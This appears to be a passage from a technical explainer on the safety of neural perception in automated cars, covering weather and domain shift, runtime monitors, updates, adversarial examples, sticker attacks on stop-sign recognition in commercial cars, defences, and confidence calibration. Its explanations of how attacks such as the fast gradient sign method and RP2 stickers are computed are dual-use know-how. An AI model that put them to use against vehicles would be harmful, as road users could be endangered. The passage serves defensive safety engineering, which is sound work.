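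HRNet, one of the best segmentation networks at the time, had a mean IoU of 80.4 out of 100 on Cityscapes. Its scores on the ACDC test images depended heavily on which data it had been trained on:

| Test images | HRNet trained on Cityscapes | HRNet trained on ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 38.4 | 74.7 |
| Night | 20.6 | 65.3 |
| Rain | 44.8 | 77.7 |
| Snow | 35.1 | 76.3 |
| All four | 35.3 | 75.0 |

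The second column of scores helps to separate the effect of distribution shift from the difficulty of the images. At night, the network trained on Cityscapes scores almost 60 points below its clear-weather result. Training on adverse images recovers about 45 of those points. Night images also seem harder in themselves, because a gap of about 15 points remains even after training on similar images.

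Not all of the drop is due to weather. Sakaridis and colleagues used a different camera from the one used for Cityscapes, and they drove in other places. They mounted the camera behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow, and in front of it at night. They labelled no clear-weather images from this camera, so their results don't show how much the network's performance would have dropped in clear weather in Switzerland. They also chose intense conditions, which makes the drop larger than it would be in milder ones.

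The network with the best clear-weather score may not be the best in adverse conditions. RefineNet, an older design, scored 43.7 on ACDC after training on Cityscapes, 8 points more than HRNet. When both were trained on ACDC, HRNet was ahead by almost 10 points. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that HRNet has enough capacity to overfit to Cityscapes.

An average over 19 classes can also mislead a team that wants to protect pedestrians about which condition to prioritize. DeepLabv3+, another network, had its lowest overall score at night, even when trained on night images. But its score for people was lowest in fog, at 53.5, compared with 67.4 at night and 78.2 in snow. Fog reduces contrast, and distant people already cover few pixels.

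### What large pretrained models have changed

Developers can now start from models trained on very large image collections. Bai, Zhuge and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, combine two of them. DINOv2 learned from images without human labels, and CLIP learned to match images with text. They keep the parameters of both models fixed and train only the parts that combine the two outputs and turn them into a segmentation, using Cityscapes alone. They then compare the result with earlier networks on ACDC and on two data sets from other places, BDD100K from the United States and the more varied Mapillary.

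| Test images | RobustNet (2021) | HGFormer (2023) | Bai and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 64.3 | 69.9 | 83.7 |
| Night | 24.3 | 52.7 | 57.9 |
| Rain | 56.0 | 72.0 | 74.2 |
| Snow | 49.8 | 68.6 | 75.3 |
| BDD100K | 50.7 | 53.4 | 67.6 |
| Mapillary | 58.6 | 66.9 | 78.5 |

The progress is large, and the new model does well in fog without any foggy images in its driving data. It still scores 26 points lower at night than in fog. HGFormer, which does not use such large pretrained models, had already achieved most of the improvement at night, so large-scale pretraining seems to have helped less at night than in fog or on American roads.

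Pretraining also makes the shift harder to define. The pretraining collections probably contain some fog and snow, so the models may do better partly because their training data were broader. A developer who has to justify the choice of data can describe the Cityscapes images but would struggle to describe a collection that someone else gathered from the web.

Another approach is to adapt a network to the new conditions with unlabelled images. In 2021, Sakaridis and colleagues tried eight such methods, and only two did better than the same network without adaptation. The best scored 45.7, below the 47.1 that the network reached with just 100 labelled adverse images. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, obtained 75.7 on the same test images using labelled Cityscapes images, unlabelled ACDC images and DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. A slowly updated copy of the network, the "teacher",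 supplies provisional labels. The method then copies patches that the teacher labels with high confidence, such as a clear piece of road, over uncertain patches of the same class, and trains the network to make the same predictions for both versions of the image.

That is slightly more than HRNet achieved in 2021 with full labels, but Li and colleagues still report a noticeable gap in general between adaptation and fully supervised training. Their method scores 90.2 on road, the class that marks where a car can drive, which is lower than HRNet's 95.3 and the scores of six earlier adaptation methods. They also suspect that the method is less effective in severe darkness, where the teacher's provisional labels are less reliable.

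A change of region can alter the correct driving behaviour as well as the appearance of a scene. *ScenePilot-4K* (2026) trained a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, on 200,000 driving samples from China and tested it on 100,000 samples each from Europe, Japan and Korea, the United States, and other countries. The model's scene descriptions transferred better than its planning, and a change from right-hand to left-hand traffic mainly affected the planning. The change in traffic side is close to a concept shift, because a similar-looking junction can require a different manoeuvre. A pedestrian detector is less exposed to this shift, because the side of the road that traffic uses doesn't change what counts as a pedestrian.

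### Collecting the right data

Willers and colleagues list justified data collection as the first mitigation for unrepresentative data. ACDC provides good evidence that it works for conditions the team has thought of. HRNet trained jointly on Cityscapes and ACDC scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, about as well as or better than the networks trained on each set alone, so adding bad-weather data did not hurt its performance in good weather. A single network trained on all four ACDC conditions also did better than four specialists, each tested on its own condition.

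Targeted collection makes the fog estimate more precise as well. To estimate a recall of about 0.70 to within three percentage points, engineers need roughly 900 pedestrians in fog. If only 2% of the pedestrians in a random sample are in fog, the sample needs about 45,000 pedestrians to include that many. Recording in fog on purpose takes less data. Engineers can then measure recall separately for each condition and weight the results by each condition's expected share of operation. They can take these shares from weather records, which cover far more hours than any test drive.

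Knowing which conditions to list is difficult. In his thesis for the KI Absicherung project, *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, Smajić (2022) tested how 21 factors affected six detectors. He judged from graphs that 16 of the factors limited performance, including fog, wetness and time of day. But the factors with the most severe effect concerned how the person appeared in the image, such as how much of the body was hidden and how clearly the outline stood out from the background. An ODD description would not normally include outline strength. Two data sets can contain the same amount of rain and the same number of pedestrians but differ in how many of those pedestrians wear dark coats in front of dark walls.

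### Confidence output and cross-checks

Confidence output should warn the car about unfamiliar images, though it does not prevent a shift. ACDC allows a limited test of these warnings because its labels mark the regions that people could not identify from the image alone. Useful confidence values should be low in those regions and high elsewhere.

Sakaridis and colleagues scored three networks on both their predictions and their confidence. Over the four conditions together, all three scored higher when every prediction was assigned 100% confidence than when the network's highest class probability was used as its confidence. DeepLabv3+ scored 70.0 with constant confidence and 67.8 with its own probabilities. With a perfect indication of the unclear regions it would have scored 73.3, so better confidence values could help. The networks had been trained on adverse images, so the test does not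 include the shift from clear weather to bad.

A car can also check for perception errors without relying on a network's own confidence estimates. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) run one network on camera images and another on lidar data. Each produces a list of objects with their class, size and distance. A monitor calculates a safety zone from the car's speed and steering angle and checks whether the two lists agree on the objects inside it. If they don't, the car can switch to a safe reaction.

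This would probably catch many shifts that affect only the camera, such as a lens clouded by age. It would miss a person whom both networks overlook, and dense fog impairs lidar as well as cameras. Aslam and colleagues evaluated the monitor only qualitatively, with a model car in a laboratory, and did not measure its rates of missed failures or false alarms.

### Updating after release

Of the three mitigations, only updating can teach a network about things that did not exist during development. Willers and colleagues list it for a changing world but not for unrepresentative data, although a recording sent back from a car could reveal either problem.

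Cars first have to pick out useful recordings. Disagreement between sensors or low confidence can trigger a recording. Aslam and colleagues describe another monitor that checks whether the current situation resembles those considered in development. Another option is shadow mode, in which software runs in cars without controlling them. Tesla announced this mode after a 2016 crash in which its Autopilot failed to detect a white-sided lorry against a bright sky, despite more than 200 million kilometres of earlier testing.

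The developers then label the recordings, work out what the failures have in common, and add suitable images to the training data before they train, validate and install a new version. ISO 21448 already requires part of this loop. According to Abrecht and colleagues, manufacturers must monitor the system in the field to check their estimate of the remaining risk and find new risks as the surroundings change.

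If the network misses a pedestrian with high confidence and no monitor detects a problem, the car sends no recording. The recordings developers receive therefore come mostly from situations that the monitors can already detect. Developers also need a random sample from the fleet, which people label regardless of what the network reported. This sample would show that 15% of the pedestrians are now in fog, and it would give an unbiased estimate of recall.

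### Why each new version reopens the safety evidence

Retraining can change every parameter of a network, so engineers can't retest only the functions that a change affects, as they often can with ordinary software. Networks with equal scores can have different weaknesses, so the old version's test results are weak evidence about the new one.

Suppose an update raises a detector's recall in fog from 0.70 to 0.85 and lowers its recall in dry weather from 0.95 to 0.94. If 15% of pedestrians are in fog, overall recall rises from 0.9125 to 0.9265. If only 2% are, it falls from 0.945 to about 0.938. The update raises overall recall only where more than 6.25% of pedestrians are in fog, so it would make cars on a foggy coast safer and cars in a dry inland region slightly less safe.

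The averages also don't show which people the network misses. Suppose that out of 1,000 pedestrians in dry weather, the old version misses 50 and the new one misses 60. If both versions miss the same 30 people, the new version misses another 30 whom the old one found. Some of these could be children or wheelchair users, so the team has to compare the two versions pedestrian by pedestrian and examine the new failures.

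Engineers also chose the settings of other parts of the car to suit the old network's outputs, including the confidence threshold for braking, the tracker's settings and the monitor's limits. A new version may produce generally higher confidence scores or place its bounding boxes slightly differently, so the engineers have to check these settings again, along with the running time on the car's computer.

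Test data also becomes less reliable as a team reuses it for repeated releases. If an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing the final test by luck, and a team submits ten unsafe versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Developers therefore need fresh test images from time to time, and these must reflect the conditions that made the update necessary.

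After an update, a team can reuse the hazards, the ODD description and the requirements as long as the car's function does not change, and can automate many of the tests. But if labelling, training and validation take three months, an update cannot help with fog that arrives next week. Until the new version is ready, the car needs a simpler protection, such as driving more slowly in fog or disabling automated driving.

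## Brittleness to small changes in the input

A perception network can also fail on a familiar street because of a small change in the image. Abrecht and colleagues call a network brittle when input changes that leave the local meaning of a scene intact can greatly change its prediction. Together, the two Bosch catalogues list four forms of this weakness.

Brittleness to small input changes takes four forms. The first is failure under natural corruptions, such as sensor noise, blur, changed light or weather that disturbs the image, although a whole season of fog is closer to a change of operating domain. The second is failure under shifts and rotations, when the same object appears a few pixels further left or at an unusual angle. The third is failure on adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes someone has deliberately computed to mislead the network. The fourth is flicker, where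 a network finds an object in one video frame and loses it in the next although hardly anything has moved.

Learned shortcuts are one cause of brittleness, though a network can be brittle without them. In an example that Abrecht and colleagues cite, a network detects a person after someone pastes a guitar over a picture of a monkey.

### Why tiny changes add up

The best-known explanation of adversarial examples comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and needs only a linear model. Imagine a detector that multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "pedestrian". The inputs run from 0 to 1, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may change each input by at most 0.01, which is two or three brightness levels in an ordinary image. The attacker lowers every input with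 a positive weight and raises every input with a negative one. All the small effects then point the same way, and the score moves by

$$\varepsilon \, m \, n = 0.01 \times 0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 1.0$$

where ε is the change per input, *m* the average size of a weight and *n* the number of inputs. If the score was 0.5, it is now −0.5 and the pedestrian has disappeared.

Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its effects mostly cancel. It typically moves the score by about 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundredth as much as the attack. With a million inputs and weights a tenth as large, random noise would still move the score by about 0.01, but the attack would move it by 10, so higher resolution helps the attacker. Natural corruptions fall between these two cases. They aren't designed to fool the network, but fog, for example, lightens neighbouring pixels together, so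 its effects may not cancel as those of independent noise do.

For a real network, the attacker replaces the weights with the gradient of the loss *J*, which indicates for every pixel whether making it brighter or darker would increase the error:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The fast gradient sign method computes a change to the input with one backward pass through the network. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to make GoogLeNet, an image classifier, label a picture differently by changing pixel values by the smallest step in an 8-bit image. For the handwritten digits in MNIST, they allowed changes of 0.25 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, which leave the digits readable to people. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

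In a deep network, the attacker needs a new gradient for each image, whereas in the linear model one pattern works for all of them. Deep networks are also only piecewise linear. Their most common building block, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the network's response bends wherever a unit switches on or off. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are still linear enough for the arithmetic to hold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted these bends and found significantly more in the direction of the attack than in a random one. It also found that the original image and its adversarial version lay in different linear regions.

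This contradicts the assumption behind the linear explanation, but the attack still works. The linear model explains why many small changes can matter and where to look for them, but it can't predict how much a deep network's output will change.

### Detections that come and go

A detector's output can flicker without an attack. Abrecht and colleagues describe a detector that finds an object only sporadically over a short video sequence, or whose confidence varies widely, even though the images barely change. This causes problems for components that use the output, such as the tracker.

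Many trackers wait for several detections before they accept an object as real, to avoid braking for false alarms. If a tracker requires *k* detections in a row and the network finds the person in each frame with probability *p*, independently of the other frames, the average wait in frames is

$$\frac{1 - p^{k}}{p^{k}(1 - p)}$$

For *k* = 3, this is 3.7 frames at *p* = 0.9 and 14 frames at *p* = 0.5. At ten images per second, a car at 30 km/h covers almost 12 metres in 14 frames, nearly its full 13-metre stopping distance. A detector that found the person only in every other frame would never start a track, but its recall would be 50%, the same as that of a detector that missed the person in the first half of the sequence and found them in every frame of the second. Developers therefore need to measure stability over time as well as recall.

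### What an attacker is able to change

Developers have to decide what an attacker could do before they choose a defence against deliberate attacks. Willers and colleagues call this assumption a threat model. A common threat model lets the attacker change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, such as the 0.01 per input above. Others let the attacker change a small area, called a patch, by any amount, or rotate the image.

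The choice matters because a defence against one kind of attack may do nothing against another. In the linear example, an attacker could also change 200 of the 10,000 inputs by 0.5 each, which again moves the score by 200 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 1.0. A guarantee for changes of up to 0.01 per input would not cover this attack, because each changed input moves by 50 times that limit.

Willers and colleagues consider attacks within a pixel budget an improbable threat to cars, since the attacker would have to alter images inside the car's computer. The attacker would have to break into each car separately. By contrast, one printed sticker placed in the scene can affect every passing car whose network is vulnerable to it. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an inconspicuous dotted sticker that covers part of the camera instead. It affects everything the camera records, but the attacker has to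 reach each car.

No threat model is right by default, so a team has to justify the one it chooses, even if that model excludes attacks, as it does in the rail project safe.trAIn. Part of the justification is what the attacker is assumed to know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's parameters, while in a black-box attack they may have to compute the adversarial pattern on another network and hope that it also fools the target.

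### Stickers on a stop sign

A physical attack has to survive changes that a digital one never meets. The car approaches from different distances and angles, the light varies, the camera can't resolve tiny changes, and a printer can't reproduce every colour. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, built these difficulties into the calculation of the stickers. In simplified form, they looked for the pattern δ that minimises

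$$\lambda \lVert M\delta \rVert + \mathrm{NPS} + \operatorname{mean}_i \, J\left(f(x_i + T_i(M\delta)),\, y^{*}\right)$$

The mask *M* confines the pattern to chosen areas of the sign, and the first term keeps the change small. NPS penalises colours that a printer can't produce. The last term is the classifier's error relative to the attacker's target answer *y\**, averaged over many photographs of the sign. *T* adjusts the pattern to the perspective of each photograph. To place the mask, the researchers first computed a pattern for the whole sign and looked for the areas where it was concentrated. They shaped the result like graffiti, which people tend to ignore.

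Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made one classifier give the wrong answer the attackers had chosen in 100% of laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames filmed while driving towards a sign in a field test. Against another classifier, which correctly classified 95.7% of ordinary test images, stickers succeeded in 80% of stationary tests and 87.5% of frames from the moving car.

These were small classifiers the researchers had trained themselves. They received images already cropped to the sign, whereas a car's network first has to find the sign in the whole scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* cites a test from the same year in which such stickers did not fool leading detectors. Eykholt and colleagues also had full access to the networks, which they justified partly by arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a car's network.

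### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed to have consistently fooled the sign recognition of one commercial car in realistic driving conditions. The first larger comparison, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 and was much less favourable to the attacker. It was presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2025. Wang, Xie and colleagues saw no general way to reverse-engineer such closed systems, so they computed their stickers on two publicly available detectors.

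Researchers rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and tested them on stop signs and 25 mph signs. Counting only the signs each car supports, there were 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, and they ran each one three times. In 28 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, both involving the same car and a stop sign, the attack succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks on unfamiliar networks.

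Part of the explanation may be a feature that three of the four cars share. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. The three cars still treated the sign as present. A hiding attack against such a car has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, while someone who wants the car to register a false sign needs to succeed only once. If an attack works with probability *x* in each of *m* such moments, independently, then

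$$P(\text{hide}) = x^{m}, \qquad P(\text{false sign}) = 1 - (1 - x)^{m}$$

With *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, hiding a stop sign succeeds 3% of the time and faking one succeeds 97% of the time. The memory that protects a car against hidden signs also makes it easier to fool with fake ones. Wang and colleagues did not test fake signs on the commercial cars.

Such lasting memory can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth car no longer remembered the sign after 20 seconds, the shortest gap tested, and still resisted every attack. The risk on the road could also be higher than the tests suggest. Three failures out of three attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 63% for that combination. All runs took place at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in sunshine. If a car needs one second to memorise a sign and can first recognise it at 50 metres, it has about 22 chances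 to memorise it at 5 mph but only three at 35 mph. An attack with a 90% chance of working in each second would then hide the sign in 10% of approaches at 5 mph and 73% at 35 mph.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate includes every car from five brands, although for four of those brands they tested only one model.

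### Adversarial training and its price

Willers and colleagues considered two defences effective to at least some degree in 2020. The more common one is adversarial training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the images as recorded. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), researchers proposed minimising the loss on the worst version of each image that the threat model permits:

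$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

The set *S* contains all changes the attacker may make, so developers need a threat model to write down the objective. The inner part is a search for the most damaging change δ, and the outer part adjusts the parameters θ to withstand it. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network. The usual approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several small steps in the direction that increases the loss and returns to *S* whenever a step leaves it. PGD may miss the strongest attack, so a network that resists it isn't guaranteed to resist every change in *S*. Developers can also define *S* in terms of rotations or stickers instead of a pixel budget.

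Goodfellow and colleagues had tried a simpler version, training on an equal mix of ordinary digits and digits altered in a single step. The error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They tested with the same one-step method used in training, so this is little evidence about stronger attacks. The model's average confidence in its remaining errors was still 81.4%. Training with random noise instead left the error between 86% and 90%, which fits the observation that random changes mostly cancel.

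When adversarial training uses ten PGD steps, each parameter update needs eleven passes through the network instead of one, so a one-week training run takes eleven weeks. In 2021, Houben and colleagues still counted adversarial training among the most effective defences, but called it inefficient for this reason.

The loss of ordinary accuracy has a less obvious cause. Suppose each of the 10,000 inputs in the linear example is, on average, 0.005 above its midpoint when a person is present and 0.005 below it when not. Each input has a standard deviation of 0.25, fifty times larger, so it is almost useless on its own. Together, though, the inputs give an average score of +0.5 or −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the detector is right about 98% of the time. An attacker who can change each input by 0.01 can reverse all of these small differences, which reduces the detector's accuracy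 to about 2%. The only safe option is to ignore these inputs, which means losing information that works very well when nobody attacks.

Adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy on unaltered images. On the digits, it lowered the error on these images from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to 0.78% with a larger network. Digits are easy, though, and a network can presumably recognise them without faint clues. Distant pedestrians cover few pixels, so they give a detector fewer strong clues. Abrecht and colleagues warn that adversarial training may also make a network less robust to some natural corruptions. A team that protects its detector against stickers therefore has to test it again for noise and blur.

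### Certified bounds

The other defence that Willers and colleagues accepted is to calculate a limit on how much harm an attack could do, instead of searching for the worst attack. This calculation is simple for the linear detector. An attack can move the score by at most 1.0, so any pedestrian with a score above 1.0 is certain to remain detected.

The bends in a deep network's activation functions make the exact calculation too hard, so the method draws simpler shapes around them. For example, if the input to a ReLU can lie anywhere between −1 and 3, its output follows a bent line from 0 to 3, and the method replaces that line with the triangle that encloses it. At an input of 0, the real output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.75. By carrying these shapes through every layer, engineers get a limit on the network's output that no attack within the threat model can exceed.

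Because the triangles include outputs that the network can never produce, the limit is pessimistic, and the method may fail to certify an image on which no attack could succeed. Developers can train the network to keep the limits tight, but Willers and colleagues note that this takes considerably longer than ordinary training, even with later improvements. The certificate also covers only the changes in its threat model. A proof about tiny pixel changes is strong evidence that the network meets a requirement on sensor noise within that budget, but it provides no evidence of robustness to stickers.

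### AugMix

Natural corruptions need a different kind of training. Developers could add blurred and noisy images to the training data, but networks tend to memorise the particular alterations they are shown. Applying several alterations in sequence adds variety but quickly ruins the image. The method in *AugMix* (2019) avoids both problems by applying a few random chains of simple operations to copies of the same image and blending the results into one.

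A second component, the consistency loss, penalises differences between the network's predictions for versions of the same image. If the network assigns "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 for the original, 0.9 for one blend and 0.3 for another, the loss uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the three predictions are from their average. Training then pushes the predictions closer together.

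In KI Absicherung, Hüger reported better robustness and generalisation on corruptions that were not part of the training. If each step uses the original and two blends, the network processes three images instead of one, far fewer than the eleven passes in the PGD example. The benefit for a car depends on which corruptions are tested. Houben and colleagues criticise the usual sets because some of the effects may not be relevant to the application, and warn that a team could become overconfident in its network. A detector that copes with 14 standard corruptions may still fail with a wet windscreen at night.

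### Broken defences and the Wiener filter

Many defences seemed effective when published but failed soon afterwards. Willers and colleagues list three groups of these defences. Distillation trains a network on the graded outputs of another network instead of on plain labels. Input transformations, such as JPEG compression, are meant to remove the attack from the image. Gradient obfuscation hides the gradient that an attacker would use.

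Hiding the gradient does not remove the weakness. A defence might round every input of the linear detector to the nearest 0.01. Tiny changes then have no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the fast gradient sign method finds nothing. But an attacker can compute the pattern on the detector without the rounding. The pattern changes each input by 0.01, which rounding does not remove, so the score still moves by 1.0. Developers should therefore test a defence against attackers who know about it. The same applies to a second network that detects attacks, since an attacker can try to fool both networks at once.

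The Wiener filter that the KI Absicherung partners tested is also an input transformation. It relies on a finding in *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense* (2020). An attack that is invisible in the image itself leaves clear traces when a computer breaks the image down into frequencies, from broad gradations of brightness to fine texture. These traces depend strongly on the network's architecture but hardly on the image or type of attack. Engineers can therefore calculate one filter in advance. In the car, the software converts each image into frequencies, multiplies each frequency by a fixed factor, converts the result back and passes it to the network. In the textbook form of the filter, the factor is

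$$G = \frac{P_{\text{image}}}{P_{\text{image}} + P_{\text{attack}}}$$

where *P* is the average strength of the image or the attack at that frequency. If the image is nine times as strong as the attack, the filter keeps 90% of the signal, and if the attack is nine times as strong, it keeps 10%.

The filter needs no retraining and only two conversions per image, so it takes much less computation than adversarial training. But it also weakens the same frequencies in images that have not been attacked, which could remove fine detail such as a distant pedestrian. Because the traces depend on the architecture, engineers would have to recalculate the filter when they change the design. The history of input transformations suggests that the filter may fail against an attacker who knows it, because the attacker can compute gradients through its fixed multiplications and additions. The filter is also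 unlikely to help much against a sticker, whose strong edges spread over many frequencies.

### Detection and segmentation in 2025 and 2026

In 2021, Houben and colleagues found that researchers had evaluated most robust training methods on small image-classification datasets, and very few rigorously on detection or segmentation. Classifiers remain a common target. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested classifiers on altered traffic signs printed on A4 paper and photographed from several distances and angles. The attack became less successful with distance, which the paper relates to the small size of the prints. A 21-centimetre copy at 10 metres looks the same size as a 75-centimetre sign at about 36 metres.

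For detectors, the simulations by Wang and colleagues are more informative. They printed the stickers, filmed them outdoors at up to 30 metres, and calculated how often each attack would hide a stop sign in single frames and from a car that remembers signs it has seen. They tested detectors that the attacker knew, all older versions of YOLO, and six others, including the newer YOLOv8 and two transformer-based designs.

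| Attack | Known detector: frames | Known detector: whole approach | Six other detectors: frames | Six other detectors: whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, by Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB (2019) | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE (2022) | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Current detectors are still brittle on single frames, since stickers computed for another network hide the sign more than a third of the time. The attacks succeed less often over a whole approach because the car remembers earlier detections, not because the network is better. The RP2 attack hides the sign from a detector known to the attacker in almost every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where the car has another chance to detect it.

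A car can remember for a minute where a stop sign stands, but this protection does not carry over to people, because pedestrians move and trackers typically keep an object they no longer detect for three seconds at most. Houben and colleagues listed attacks on person detection among the realistic threats. For segmentation, the large gains of 2026 in fog and rain were measured on test sets without deliberate attacks, so they don't show whether the newer networks also resist adversarial patches.

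## Unreliable confidence

Better data and more robust training do not eliminate all perception errors, so other parts of the car need a way to identify unreliable detections. The confidence value that comes with each detection could help with this, but networks often assign high confidence to wrong detections. A misleading value can turn a limited perception error into a dangerous decision.

### What depends on the score

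Willers and colleagues note that confidence information may not improve perception itself, but they call it "a vital enabler" of a safety argument. Sensor fusion and handover to the driver both depend on this information.

Suppose a lidar network gives a shape ahead a probability of 0.9 of being a pedestrian, and a camera network gives it 0.05. If the networks' errors are independent and a pedestrian was as likely as not beforehand, the combined odds are the product of the separate odds:

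$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.47$$

This is a probability of 32%, so a car that brakes above 50% would drive on. But suppose 30% of the shapes that the camera network scores at 0.05 are pedestrians. Replacing 0.05 with 0.3 raises the odds to about 3.9 and the probability to 79%, so the car would brake. The camera network's overconfidence outweighed the lidar network's correct detection.

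Handing control to a human also depends on reliable confidence. *Towards Building Self Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification* (Oksuz, 2023) proposes that detectors estimate their uncertainty for a whole image, so that they can flag a scene for human intervention. If a car hands over control whenever confidence falls below 0.6, an overconfident network will rarely trigger the handover, even in scenes it gets wrong.

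### The softmax score

The last layer of a classification network produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into positive scores that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Developers often use a network's highest output score as its confidence. Nothing in the formula for this score relates it to how often the network is right, even though it looks like a probability.

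Softmax scores add up to 1 over a closed set of classes. A network with only the classes pedestrian, car and background therefore has to divide the whole probability among them, even when the camera records a deer. For this reason, Abrecht and colleagues reject interpreting softmax scores as probabilities of being correct. The network can assign unknown objects to the background class, but a score of 0.98 for "background" would be dangerous if the object were a deer on the road.

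Training also pushes scores toward extremes. The cross-entropy loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the score of the correct class, so it falls from 0.105 at a score of 0.9 to 0.010 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that once a network classifies almost all training images correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising the scores. The network then gives similarly high scores to new images, where more of its answers are wrong.

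Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on small photographs from 100 classes. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test loss rose, so it chose the right class more often but its probabilities became less accurate. Deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown the cause.

Later work on perception found both overconfidence and underconfidence. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) reports that the processing steps after a detector's last layer also change its calibration. In one example with Faster R-CNN, predictions became underconfident for the object classes and overconfident for the background class. For a car, overconfidence in the background class is probably the worse error.

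The Bosch catalogue cites a 2019 proof by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf that ReLU networks usually make high-confidence predictions for inputs far from the training data. Along a straight line away from the training data, each logit eventually changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the two highest logits usually keeps growing. With two classes, if the gap starts at zero and grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the higher softmax score is 0.73 at a distance of 2, 0.993 at 10 and 0.99995 at 20.

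The proof shows that such a network has no built-in tendency to become less certain as its inputs become less familiar. It doesn't show that every strange image gets a high confidence score, because pixel values have a maximum and camera images therefore can't be arbitrarily far from the training data.

### Measuring calibration error

Calibration means that about 80 of every 100 detections with confidence 0.8 are correct. To measure it, engineers sort the detections into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its precision, the share of detections that are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighted by the number of detections in each bin, and the maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap:

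$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{prec}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\right|, \qquad \mathrm{MCE} = \max_m \left|\mathrm{prec}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

Here *n* is the number of detections and *n<sub>m</sub>* the number in bin *m*. The following example has 100 detections:

| Detections | Average confidence | Precision | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.060 |
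| 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.08 and the maximum calibration error (MCE) is 0.10. Willers and colleagues warn that both values depend heavily on the number of bins. If all 100 detections share one bin, the average confidence is 0.85 and the precision is 0.77. The ECE remains 0.08 because the detector is overconfident in all three groups. The MCE falls to 0.08.

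Smaller bins can reveal errors that cancel out in larger ones. Suppose the first group has 30 detections at 0.92, of which 29 are correct, and 30 at 0.98, of which 22 are correct. Giving each half its own bin raises the ECE to about 0.11 and the MCE to about 0.25. But bins can be too small. If every detection has its own bin, even a perfectly calibrated detector with scores around 0.9 has an ECE of about 0.18, because each detection is either right or wrong.

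A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not make confidence scores useful. If 77 of a detector's 100 detections were correct and it gave all of them a confidence of 0.77, its ECE would be zero, but the scores would not help the car separate the correct detections from the false ones.

Detectors also produce many boxes with scores near zero, which *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists as a drawback of using ECE for detection. Adding 900 false boxes with a confidence of 0.01 to the example would reduce the ECE from 0.08 to 0.017, although the original detections would be no better calibrated.

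Calibration results also depend on the score below which detections are discarded. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) criticise the common practice of measuring calibration only on detections that score above 0.30. Cal-DETR, a training method, had the lowest calibration error at that threshold, but a simple correction after training did better at all the other thresholds they compared. They recommend choosing a suitable threshold for each detector and measuring both calibration and accuracy on the detections that remain.

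### Boxes, positions and missed objects

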